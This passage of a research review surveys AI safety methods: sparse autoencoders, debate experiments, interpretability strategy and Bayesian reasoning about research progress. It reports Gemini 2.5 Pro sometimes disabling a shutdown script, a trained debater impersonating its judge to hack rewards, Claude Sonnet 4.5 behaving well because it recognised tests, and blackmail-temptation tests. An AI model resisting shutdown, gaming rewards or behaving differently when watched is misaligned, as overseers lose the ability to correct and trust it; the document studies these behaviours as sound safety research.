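None of this supports the kind of claim researchers hoped to make in 2022, such as that a model will never deceive people, because all the successes involve finding something rather than ruling something out. The toxic persona feature is a step towards the monitoring Anthropic hoped for in 2023, although once researchers know about such a feature, they can collect examples and train an ordinary probe to watch for it instead.

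The successes do fit a smaller part of the original plan, which was to find dangers that nobody had thought to test for. Before the probing results came in, researchers had described such discovery as one benefit of a complete list of a model's features. Peng and colleagues made it the main reason to use an incomplete list.

A tool should get only limited credit for successes that researchers emphasize after it has failed elsewhere. Smith and colleagues compared their own position to having a hammer and looking for a nail, and noted that one success doesn't show that a method will work in less carefully chosen cases. Suppose researchers try a useless tool on 20 tasks, and it has a 10% chance of looking good on each by luck. The chance that it looks good at least once is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, so people who hear mainly about successes will usually hear of one even though the tool is useless.

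A new use for SAEs can be made more credible by a reason that doesn't depend on the results, or by a fair comparison with other methods on new tasks. Peng and colleagues have such a reason, which is that SAEs, unlike probes, don't need labels. In comparisons, SAEs beat the alternatives at generating hypotheses about text, at least in tests by the method's developers. A plain probe could do similar work in finding faults in datasets. In AuditBench, the comparison closest to the original safety aims, prompting the model in many different ways worked much better than using SAEs.

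## Debate once language models could argue, 2018 to 2026

Unlike probes and sparse autoencoders, which read a model's activations, debate uses only what models write, so researchers had to wait for models that could argue. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI systems each give an answer and take turns making short statements, then a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards that system. The two may give the same answer, but in most experiments researchers assign them opposite ones.

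The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, honesty is the best way to win, even when both systems are much more capable than the judge. Irving and colleagues illustrated this with the task of counting prime numbers. Suppose one system, Alice, claims there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and the other system, Bob, points to a half where her count is wrong. She then splits that half, and so on, until she has to claim that a single number such as 91 is prime. The judge only has to check some additions and notice that 91 = 7 × 13. In theory, if both sides play perfectly, a judge who can only make quick checks can settle questions that would take far too long to answer directly.

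### Pixels and people in place of models

In 2018 language models were still too far from human level at conversation to test debate with, so Irving and colleagues used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small network trained to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen pixels. An honest player and a liar saw the whole image, each named a digit, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge.

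| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Images on which the honest player won |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% |

The test was demanding because the honest player had to beat all nine possible lies to win an image. But neither player could lie about a pixel, and the judge could not see the rest of the image. Irving and colleagues hid the image because they wanted to study debaters more capable than the judge. Such systems barely existed, so they used debaters who had more information than the judge instead of better reasoning. They also built a website where people debated whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and the honest player usually won in informal games.

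In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) proposed experiments with people as debaters because machine learning was "currently too primitive to do many interesting tasks" (quoted by the technology publisher Packt). They expected success to depend mainly on the judge. A good judge would follow arguments she could not have thought of herself, while a biased one would reward debaters for exploiting her biases. They suggested, only as an intuition, that debate might work above some threshold of judging ability and fail below it.

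In studies from 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that human debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve judges' accuracy on hard reading questions, as Kenton, Siegel and colleagues recount in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). In 2023 Michael and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters were skilled people, but not when GPT-4 replaced them.

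### When the judge cannot see the text

Language models passed this test the following year. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories, each with one right and one wrong answer. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read the story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge never saw the story, but a tool marked every quotation that came from it. To make the debaters more persuasive, the researchers generated 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most convincing.

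Researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question the model. In consultancy, the model argued for the wrong answer half the time.

| What the judge had | Language-model judge | Human judge |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 48% | 60% |
| A consultant | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | not tested |

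Debate closed about three fifths of the accuracy gap between a language-model judge that had only the question and one that could read the whole story. Judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. The 2018 proposal depends on the effect seen in debate, because training debaters to win makes them more persuasive.

Another comparison casts doubt on how much the arguing itself contributed. Language-model judges did much better when Khan and colleagues let the debaters present only quotations than when they allowed both quotations and arguments, and accuracy fell when they allowed only arguments. The judges seem to have benefited mainly from seeing passages chosen by two opponents, much as the judge of the digits benefited from well-chosen pixels. Khan and colleagues limited their conclusions to debates with verified evidence, because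 a debater could otherwise invent a story in which the wrong answer was right.

### When the judge can see everything

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether debate also helps when the judge has the same information as the debaters. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. In the other six, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Five of these included mathematics, logic and science questions, and the sixth used images. Gemini Pro 1.5 played both debaters, and four models served as judges.

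Debate beat consultancy on all types of task, but consultancy is a weak baseline, because a consultant who is wrong half the time can easily leave a judge worse off than no consultant. The more useful baseline is the judge answering alone, without seeing any article.

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, article hidden | Debate compared with answering alone, nothing hidden (text tasks) |
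|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | no better | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better | better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | better | no significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the debaters) | better | worse |

Here *p* is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if debate had no effect. With four judges, one value of 0.037 is weak evidence. Even where debate helped judges who could not see the article, giving them the article worked better.

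The results for Gemma 7B fit the idea that debate needs a judge above some threshold of ability, but that doesn't explain why Gemini Pro 1.5, the best judge, also did worse with debate when nothing was hidden from it. The debaters were copies of the same model, so they had nothing to add. Debate seems to need a judge that is good enough to follow the arguments but still lacks something the debaters can supply.

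Kenton and colleagues also tested cases where a model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, which is closer to real use. Judges were much better at rejecting a wrong choice when an opponent argued against it than when a lone consultant defended it, though they also rejected more correct choices when there was an opponent. The researchers remained optimistic, partly because developers train models to answer questions and rarely to judge debates. They had also only prompted models to debate, whereas the original proposal was to train them to do it.

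### What the judge has to lack

Two studies from 2026 suggest that debaters can help a judge even when they have no hidden text to draw on. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used programming problems and grid puzzles that the judge could see in full. One model proposed a solution, and a second copy of that model, acting as critic, could agree or disagree. In the baseline, the model defended its solution without a critic. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones.

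| Task | Debater and share it solves alone | Judge and share it solves alone | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, 73.7% | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, 67.7% | gpt-oss-20B, 59.0% | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | Qwen3-4B, 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 62.5% | Gemini 3 Flash, 12.5% | 14.0 |
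| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, 60.5% | Claude Opus 4.5, 28.8% | 15.7 |

Having a debater who is better at solving problems does not guarantee that debate helps. The first two programming pairs had almost the same gap in solving ability, but debate helped only one of them. In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at telling them apart, and judges often summarised the critic's objections instead of checking them. This explanation fits the data, but with only five pairs it remains a hypothesis. A single critique provided most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

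Judges can know less than debaters even when no text is hidden from them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate facts about ten little-known technologies, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. The debaters had no private documents, but they knew far more about the topics than the judges did. About half the judges started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. After reading a debate, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy brought no improvement. The gain is significant, though 57.6% is not far above guessing. They also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not significant.

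Language-model judges had less to gain in this experiment. When not told to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2 was already right 84.8% of the time and improved to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop was not quite statistically significant.

It is also uncertain whether honesty would keep its advantage against a determined liar. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) presents the result in its title as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But developers train these models to be honest, which may make them unusually poor liars. Khan and colleagues named this as a limitation of their own study.

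### Training models to debate

In August 2026 Google DeepMind published a test much closer to the original proposal. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, using only the verdicts of a weaker judge model as the reward. Such training risks reward hacking, where the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of solving the problems.

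In the debate version, Alice writes a solution, Bob criticises it, and the judge votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six votes favour Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. The same model plays both roles and learns from both. The baseline version does not include Bob.

Without Bob, Alice soon learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. About 90% of her solutions contained them when she was 30% of the way through training. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. The peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when the researchers used the true answers as the reward. Debate therefore recovered

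(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of what the judge's mistakes had cost. Staying near the peak matters more than the extra two points, because without true answers nobody would know when to stop training.

Neither player had a hidden text. The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems on its own, and the trained model soon overtook it, so the two differed in ability in the way Irving and colleagues had in mind. A weaker judge also did better when Alice had an extra turn to answer Bob, whereas extra turns had made no difference in the 2024 experiments with untrained debaters.

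The result depended on limiting Bob's critiques to 150 words. In early runs he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts. The limit prevented this, but it also prevents a critic from explaining a subtle error at length. The researchers think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. They report that accuracy also rose in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), but that the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The two experiments differ in at least one way. Wells and colleagues weakened their starting model by limiting how long it could reason. The DeepMind team says the model had little room left to improve on the easier of their problems, and thinks this was the reason for weakening it.

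### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Debates between people exposed another difficulty, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can build an argument with a flaw that neither side can locate, which leaves the honest debater with nothing to show the judge. In the example with the primes, Bob has to know which half of the range Alice has miscounted. He can count the primes below 100, but if the range is astronomically large, he may be sure that her total is wrong without being able to say where.

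In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed rules under which the honest side can win with limited computation. Their *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addressed the problem of hidden flaws more directly. In this protocol, a prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives each a probability. The prover then picks one and argues that its probability is too high or too low.

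As an invented example, suppose a false proof has 100 steps, one of them is wrong, and neither side can find it. The estimator gives each step a probability of 99%. If the steps are treated as independent, the chance that all of them are right is only

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so the estimator can doubt the proof without finding the mistake. If the prover picks a step at random and insists that it is correct, it will be right 99 times in 100, exactly as the estimator said, so on average it gains nothing.

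The drawback is that the protocol would also reject a correct proof, which would look the same to an estimator who cannot check the steps. An honest prover is sure to win only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion changes little when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. Many true claims may have no such argument that anyone can find. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a simpler protocol with stronger guarantees that hold in the worst case rather than on average, but it covers the same class of stable problems. The experiments described above used much simpler rules, so they do not test these protocols.

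### A delay, and a condition the forecast missed

Debate fits best as a case of late progress. Models could argue well enough to help judges by 2024, and training them to debate reduced reward hacking in 2026. The 2024 studies had mixed results, but they left out the training that was central to the proposal, so it would be premature to call debate a disappointment because of them. The success is still partial. The training result is about mathematics with short final answers, and the DeepMind team considers it an open question whether the result carries over to subjects where nobody can check the answer, which is where people would need debate most.

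Researchers had been less clear about what success would depend on in debate than in the other two cases. Burns had said that his plan required a model to have only a few truth-like features, and Olah had named the analysis of very large models as a separate obstacle. Irving and colleagues discussed many possible problems with debate, including biased judges, and wrote that it works only if what the debaters reveal cannot be a lie. Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, came close to identifying the later difficulty when they asked whether the central claim holds "outside domains of easily fact-checkable statements". But neither group singled out an information gap as something the benefit might depend on.

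The design of the first experiments made this hard to notice. In both the digit and photograph games, the debaters had information that the judge lacked, as a substitute for greater ability, so neither game could show what would happen when the judge had the same information. Researchers could have tested that in 2019 without language models, by asking two strong chess players to debate the best move in front of a weaker player who could see the whole board.

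## How research groups changed course, 2025 to 2026

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team was cutting back its basic research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and speculated that the whole field had invested too much in them. Anthropic kept using dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, and added other tools. Some researchers at OpenAI still aimed to understand models completely but changed their method.

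### Why DeepMind cut back

No single failure, including the team's own experiment on harmful requests, would have been enough to make the team change course. But other groups had also reported poor results on probing, unlearning and steering, and the shortage of successes worried Smith and colleagues more than the failures did. They reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, people should not have to search hard for convincing cases where SAEs beat simpler methods. Most of the successes that included a clear baseline involved unusual settings or simple concepts, such as whether a text is a regular expression (a pattern programmers use to search text).

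They also thought the field's large investment in SAEs had made most sense when SAEs seemed likely to transform the rest of interpretability. A tool that helps in some situations is worth using, but it doesn't justify so large a share of a field's effort.

The team could imagine returning to SAEs if it found a particularly important and tractable question about them, or if someone made significant progress on their core problems. It still welcomed work that explains a known flaw in SAEs and checks that a change reduces it, and it saw value in SAEs that need much less compute, even if their quality is somewhat lower. The team itself chose to study how training changes a model, models that researchers have deliberately trained to deceive, and models that reason in writing before they answer.

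When the team wrote this, SAEs for large commercial models had been available to researchers for less than a year, so successes may have been scarce partly because there had been little time to look for them. OpenAI's persona features appeared three months later, but they fit the team's forecast fairly well, because the team had named investigating mysterious model behaviour as the most promising use of SAEs.

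### The pragmatic case

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned its decision about one tool into a general policy. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained that the team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. It would instead work on problems that matter directly for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed the team's leader, Neel Nanda, reported that Nanda considers the most ambitious version of the field "probably dead".

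In the post, the team criticizes its own earlier work. Through much of 2024, it judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. In the first six months after Anthropic's early results, it learned little about whether SAEs could make any given activation readable, because nobody knew what the measure implied. Zero reconstruction error would have been an excellent result, but a slightly smaller error didn't show what researchers could now do that they couldn't before. The team learned far more from probing and unlearning tasks.

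Its remedy is to tie each project to a "proxy task", a test that researchers can run on today's models and that tracks a larger safety goal. A proxy is good if success on it would convince a researcher that there had been progress toward the goal. Researchers should then try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and build something new only if these fail.

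The leading example is Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour. The rate had dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. SAEs, developed partly in the hope of finding cleaner directions, did no better. Google DeepMind notes that it is difficult in such experiments to show that the new behaviour comes from removing the awareness and isn't a side effect of disturbing the model.

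In another case, DeepMind's researchers explained a model's behavior without needing its activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems and would be shut down before finishing them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. Once the prompt stated that shutdown had priority, the model always complied.

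The post also describes projects that the team supervised. In one, every training example contained a misleading cue, and the researchers removed the matching directions from the activations during training. This could prevent emergent misalignment without changing the data. In another, researchers compared a reasoning model with the model it had been trained from and found that the two differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait". They then let the older model write the text and used the reasoning model only to decide when to backtrack. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, which suggests that training had mainly taught the model when to use a skill it already had.

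The policy assumes that research should pay off within about ten years, and it gives extra weight to the possibility that AGI arrives in two to five years. Someone confident of a much later date has less reason to hurry. The team says it would want regular tests even if AGI were 20 years away, because it doubts that long projects make steady progress without them.

### The ambitious case

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, defends the goal of fully understanding how networks work. It compares simple methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each printout gives a little information, but together they can mislead. With a proper debugger, the programmer sees at once that several assumptions were wrong.

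The essay's other main argument is that future models may differ greatly from current ones, so a method that works for unknown reasons can stop working without warning. Someone who knows why a method works can often tell when it will fail. This worry applies to the experiment on Sonnet 4.5 because, by DeepMind's account, the researchers had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model.

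Ambitious work also has usable feedback, according to the essay, although its measures are internal to interpretability. Researchers can replace a model's activations with ones predicted from written explanations of its features, then see how much worse the model performs. They can also remove everything outside a proposed circuit and check whether the behaviour remains. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers start with weaker versions and tighten them.

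The essay compares circuits as evidence of progress. In 2022, researchers explained how a small model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. OpenAI's newer work explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. However, its researchers trained new models to have sparse circuits, and the author is only guessing that the technique will extend to existing models. The work revives a version of training models without superposition, an idea Bricken and colleagues had given up on.

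A reader commenting on the essay objected that full understanding is unattainable because no person can hold all the detail in a large model. Even one fully reliable answer, the reader argued, requires ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that would overturn it. The reader saw little difference between pragmatic work and work that aims only for more reliable answers than simple methods give.

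Another reader gave a different reason to pursue the more ambitious goal of understanding models deeply. Pragmatic methods usually find a signal and then select against it. If developers discard every model in which a probe detects deception, they will tend to keep models whose deception the probe misses. Someone who understood the cause of the deception might be able to correct it directly, and might have a signal that is harder to evade. Better probes would only postpone this problem. No one has shown that deeper understanding would avoid it, since no one has such understanding of a large model.

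### Whether a tool must be useful early

DeepMind's team expected a tool with a great future to already make something new possible. Defenders of basic science usually reply that Newton could not have listed the uses of mechanics in advance, and would have chosen worse questions if he had tried. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that interpretability methods require more resources than methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs, yet have to outperform them. It argues that this selects for work that improves a score, whether or not anyone learns how the model works.

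This is a reasonable warning about a field where every project has to outperform other methods on a benchmark. It is weaker as a defence of SAEs, because their developers expected mainly engineering problems, and a tool like that should prove useful for something fairly soon.

DeepMind's requirement that work be useful is also looser than it sounds, because a proxy task can test understanding. For example, researchers might predict the smallest prompt change that will stop a model from deceiving, then try it. But the team insists that the task be downstream. It would count finding that steering with a certain direction makes blackmail more common, but not finding that an SAE entry appears to represent test awareness.

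The two sides differ more over when to apply such tests. DeepMind holds up the work of Lindsey's team as a model of pragmatism, yet Lindsey finds objective tasks useful mainly for checking a result at the end. The Sonnet 4.5 project began because researchers were curious what would happen if they steered the model towards treating a situation as real. DeepMind answers that Lindsey has unusually good judgment and early access to new models, so his team is more likely to come across something important. It advises most researchers to explore for a fixed period, which it sets at about two weeks for itself, and then look for a test.

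### What Anthropic still uses dictionaries for

In Anthropic's recent papers, dictionaries help researchers trace how a model reaches an answer, which is a more specific reason to keep them than Olah's 2023 aim of laying a foundation for later research. Researchers often do this with a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates one of the model's layers instead of rebuilding an activation. Each entry has an input side, which determines when it becomes active, and an output side, which determines what it adds. For example, one entry responds to the concept of water together with common French words, and adds the beginning of "eau". Unlike a linear probe for "water", linked entries can show which features led to a particular output. Researchers draw these links in a diagram called an attribution graph.

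The ambitious essay counts this circuit tracing as another route to full understanding, though it gives up some rigour to work on large models. DeepMind is less hopeful about reaching full understanding, and points out that dictionaries still leave a large approximation error that shows no sign of going away. But it recommends attribution graphs as a standard tool for anyone who already has trained transcoders.

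### Reading activations as words

A different response is to replace the dictionary with ordinary language. A natural-language autoencoder turns an activation into a written description and rebuilds the activation from that text, so the text replaces an SAE's sparse code. Activation oracles, which did well in one of the AuditBench cases, also use ordinary language. Sentences can express relations that a list of concepts can't, such as who is deceiving whom. But the description may be invented, and *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of the activation led to the explanation. Accurate reconstruction doesn't show that the description is true, just as it didn't show that SAE entries matched a model's concepts.

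Anthropic's July 2026 paper takes a cheaper approach that stays closer to the model's own computation. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to use, now or later. It works in two steps:

*J* = average of ∂(final activation) / ∂(activation at this layer)

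word scores = *W* × normalised(*J* × activation)

The first line measures how much slightly raising each number in an earlier layer changes each number in the last layer. *W* is the model's own table for turning its final activation into a score for every token. Gurnee and colleagues average over later positions and 1,000 texts because a single text would mix the model's general tendency to mention a concept with that text's particular use of it.

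An older method, the logit lens, leaves out *J* and so treats every layer as if it used the same coordinates. Suppose the final activation has two numbers, the score for "Mars" followed by the score for "red", and an earlier layer has them in reverse order, with activation (1, 2). With the logit lens, this comes out as mostly "red". Applying *J* swaps the numbers to give (2, 1), which is mostly "Mars".

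Gurnee and colleagues compared their lens with the logit lens, the tuned lens (which learns to predict the model's final output from each layer), and tools for auditing models.

| Test | Compared with | Result for the Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a known intermediate step in six kinds of problem | Logit and tuned lenses | Best on all six, narrowly on two |
| Removing the direction for that step in multi-step questions | Logit and tuned lenses | About twice the effect on the output |
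| Predicting the next token | Logit and tuned lenses | Worst |
| Checking claims about puzzling behaviour | SAEs | Modestly better on four claims, worse on one |
| Checking claims about puzzling behaviour | Natural-language autoencoder | Comparable on four of six cases, much worse on two |

The poor result on the next token matters little because the lens is meant to show intermediate steps. The tuned lens tends to show the answer instead of those steps.

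An arithmetic experiment gives good evidence that the model uses what the lens finds. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, then 42, then 49. Replacing 42 with 63 made the answer 70 much more likely, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made 133 more likely, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The same number led to different answers depending on which step it replaced, so the change did more than push the model towards saying "63".

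The audit is much weaker evidence. Gurnee and colleagues used the natural-language autoencoder's own results as the correct answers, which gave that method an advantage and would count any mistakes it made as correct. The investigating model also had one of the three reading tools in every condition, so the test can't show whether any of them beats varied prompting, which did much better than SAEs in AuditBench.

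The lens also can name only concepts that fit in one token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and it doesn't show how concepts relate. Its output is mostly noise in the first third of the model. Most of what a model does happens outside the representations the lens finds. Anthropic reports that Claude still interacted normally when researchers blocked these representations, but lost its more complex abilities. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful habit could become automatic and bypass these representations, so they don't claim that monitoring them is enough.

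At Anthropic's invitation, Nanda reviewed the paper in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). He was convinced that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the lens gives partial access to it. With two collaborators, he reproduced several findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, including the multilingual ones. They could not replicate the poetry and arithmetic results, which he thought could be due to their own errors or to Qwen being a weaker model. On questions about linked facts, replacing the final answer worked better than replacing the intermediate step, so that test did not clearly show multi-step reasoning in Qwen.

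Nanda expects the lens to be about as useful as SAEs, and in the same settings. The lens is easier to build, but SAEs probably capture more of the important concepts, along with more noise. He would use either to suggest explanations for strange behaviour, but wants data on false positives before relying on the lens to confirm an explanation.

Researchers can also combine the tools. Gurnee and colleagues describe an SAE entry that was most active on scientific prose, which suggests the label "technical writing", but the lens associated it with "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". When they suppressed the entry in a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the model called the scenario a test in 10 of 50 runs, down from 28. Most automatic descriptions rely on the texts that activate an entry, which would have been misleading here.

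### Fact, patience and aims

Barez and colleagues distinguish six orientations in current research. Besides the pragmatic and ambitious ones, they list work on how models learn, on the causes of behaviour across time, on models that interpret themselves, and on automating interpretability. They discuss SAEs and the Jacobian lens separately, as methods. This distinction helps clarify the changes since 2025, because a group can drop a tool without dropping its aim. In its essay, OpenAI pursues the ambitious aim largely without SAEs, while Nanda would use SAEs for pragmatic aims.

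Some of the disagreement is about aims. A company that has to decide next month whether to release a model needs evidence about that model, and partial understanding may be enough. Someone who wants assurance about systems unlike today's needs knowledge that will also apply to those systems. Neither side wants the other to stop. DeepMind calls ambitious work one bet among several, and the reader who thought full understanding was unattainable still wanted most of that research to continue.

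DeepMind and the reader who defended ambitious work on the grounds that signals can be evaded differ less in patience than they seem to. That reader thought "promising" should mean that a project could lead somewhere in ten years, perhaps with much help from AI, and DeepMind's horizon is also about ten years. They differ on how much progress a project should have to show along the way.

The factual disagreements are narrower, and experiments could settle some of them. DeepMind doubts that progress on interpretability's internal measures leads to practical abilities. The record of SAEs supports that doubt so far, since better reconstruction rarely led to better probes. The essay defending ambitious interpretability relies on stricter measures that no technique yet meets, so that record doesn't refute it. It proposes an interpretable model on the scale of OpenAI's GPT-1 as a reachable goal.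 If researchers built one and used it to predict failures that prompting and probes had missed, DeepMind would have the kind of evidence it asks for.

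## How far to revise an estimate when the tool arrives and progress does not

How much interim progress to expect from a research direction depends on how quickly a sound one would produce it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, makes this relation exact.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 0.6 chance that a direction lacked nothing but the awaited tool. The tool arrives, time passes, and nobody sees progress. To revise her estimate she needs two more numbers: how likely visible progress was by now if she was right, and how likely it was if she was wrong. As an illustration, let these be 0.7 and 0.1. The chance of seeing no progress is then 0.3 if she was right and 0.9 if she was wrong, so

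revised estimate = (0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.18 / 0.54 ≈ 0.33

The table changes only the speed she expected and keeps the other illustrative numbers the same.

| Chance of visible progress by now if she was right | Estimate after seeing none |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.14 |
| 0.7 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 |

In the bottom row, progress was equally unlikely either way, so its absence gives her no reason to revise her estimate. Two people can therefore agree on all the facts about a tool and still revise by very different amounts if one expected results within a year and the other within ten.

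An advocate can exploit this by deciding after a failure that progress was always going to be slow. That may be true, but the same advocate would probably have welcomed early success. With the original numbers, visible progress would have raised the estimate from 0.6 to 0.91. The possible revisions have to balance when weighted by their chances:

0.46 × 0.91 + 0.54 × 0.33 ≈ 0.6

So nobody can consistently treat success as good news for a direction and failure as no news at all.

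Even if debate was a sound idea, clear progress by 2024 was unlikely because nobody had yet trained strong models to debate in the way the proposal required. That year's mixed results should therefore have lowered estimates only slightly. A lack of progress with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) should lower estimates more, because their developers expected mainly engineering problems and outsiders could test a ready-made dictionary in weeks.

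### A faulty tool or an unsound direction

"The tool was not enough" covers at least two possibilities, which the calculation so far treats as one. The tool may not do its job, or it may do its job and the direction may still not advance. The following illustration uses three hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of no progress | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good tool, sound direction | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
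| Faulty tool, sound direction | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Unsound direction | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.41 |

Each product is the first number times the second. Dividing it by the sum of the products, 0.66, gives the revised probability. The probability that the tool is good and the direction is sound falls by more than half, but the probability that the direction is sound, whether or not the tool is good, falls only from 0.70 to 0.59.

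"Faulty tool" and "unsound direction" remain equally likely, because failure was equally likely under both. Further years without progress would make the "good tool" hypothesis less likely but would not change the relative odds of the other two.

Telling whether the tool or the research direction is at fault takes a result that is more likely under one explanation than the other. One way to get such a result is to test the direction with a better version of the tool than anyone could have in practice. Makelov, Lange and Nanda proposed this for SAEs. Researchers choose a task whose relevant concepts they already know, use that knowledge to compute a "supervised" dictionary, and compare the SAE's dictionary with it. If the supervised dictionary works and the SAE's doesn't, the SAE is at fault. If neither works, the whole idea of using such features is in doubt, at least for that task.

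Suppose the supervised dictionary would succeed with probability 0.8 if the direction is sound and 0.2 if it isn't. Success would then raise the chance that the direction is sound from 0.59 to 0.85, and failure would lower it to 0.27. Testing the tool on artificial data with known features can also reveal whether it is faulty, as can comparing probes on original and rebuilt activations, which Smith and colleagues did. Neither test gives much evidence about whether the direction is sound.

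Evaluators can judge a tool faulty because they used it poorly. A follow-up paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*, notes that earlier evaluations were mostly exploratory and did not try to get the best performance out of SAEs. (IOI is the task of completing sentences such as the one about Mary, John and the drink.) The steering results also changed when Jørgensen and Hansen used better descriptions of dictionary entries.

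### What losing to a simpler method can show

Sam Marks, who led the audit of a model with a hidden objective, thought the harmful-request experiment tested whether a classifier generalises better if it depends on only a few sensible concepts. He doubted that it tested SAEs at all, because he expected that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable parts might not yield probes that generalise much better than dense ones.

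His objection is about the chance that a good tool would still fail. If a perfect SAE would lose to a dense probe with probability 0.8 and a faulty one with probability 0.95, a loss lowers the estimated probability that the SAE is perfect only from 0.6 to 0.56.

Neel Nanda replied that the size of the gap mattered. He would have been happy with a close second place, but a large gap suggested to him that the SAE had not found the right concepts. He was right to consider the size, since a perfect SAE might often lose narrowly but seldom badly, and recording only "lost" discards that evidence. However, Nanda accepted that the gap could mean either that harmful intent isn't a true concept for the model or that the SAEs were bad, so the original ambiguity remains.

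Another participant in the discussion pointed out that the model's concept might differ slightly from the benchmark's, say with a correlation of 0.98 between them. An SAE that found the model's concept would be working correctly but could still fail on unusual requests. The participant suggested predicting the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request, because failure there would be harder to blame on a mismatch between human and machine concepts.

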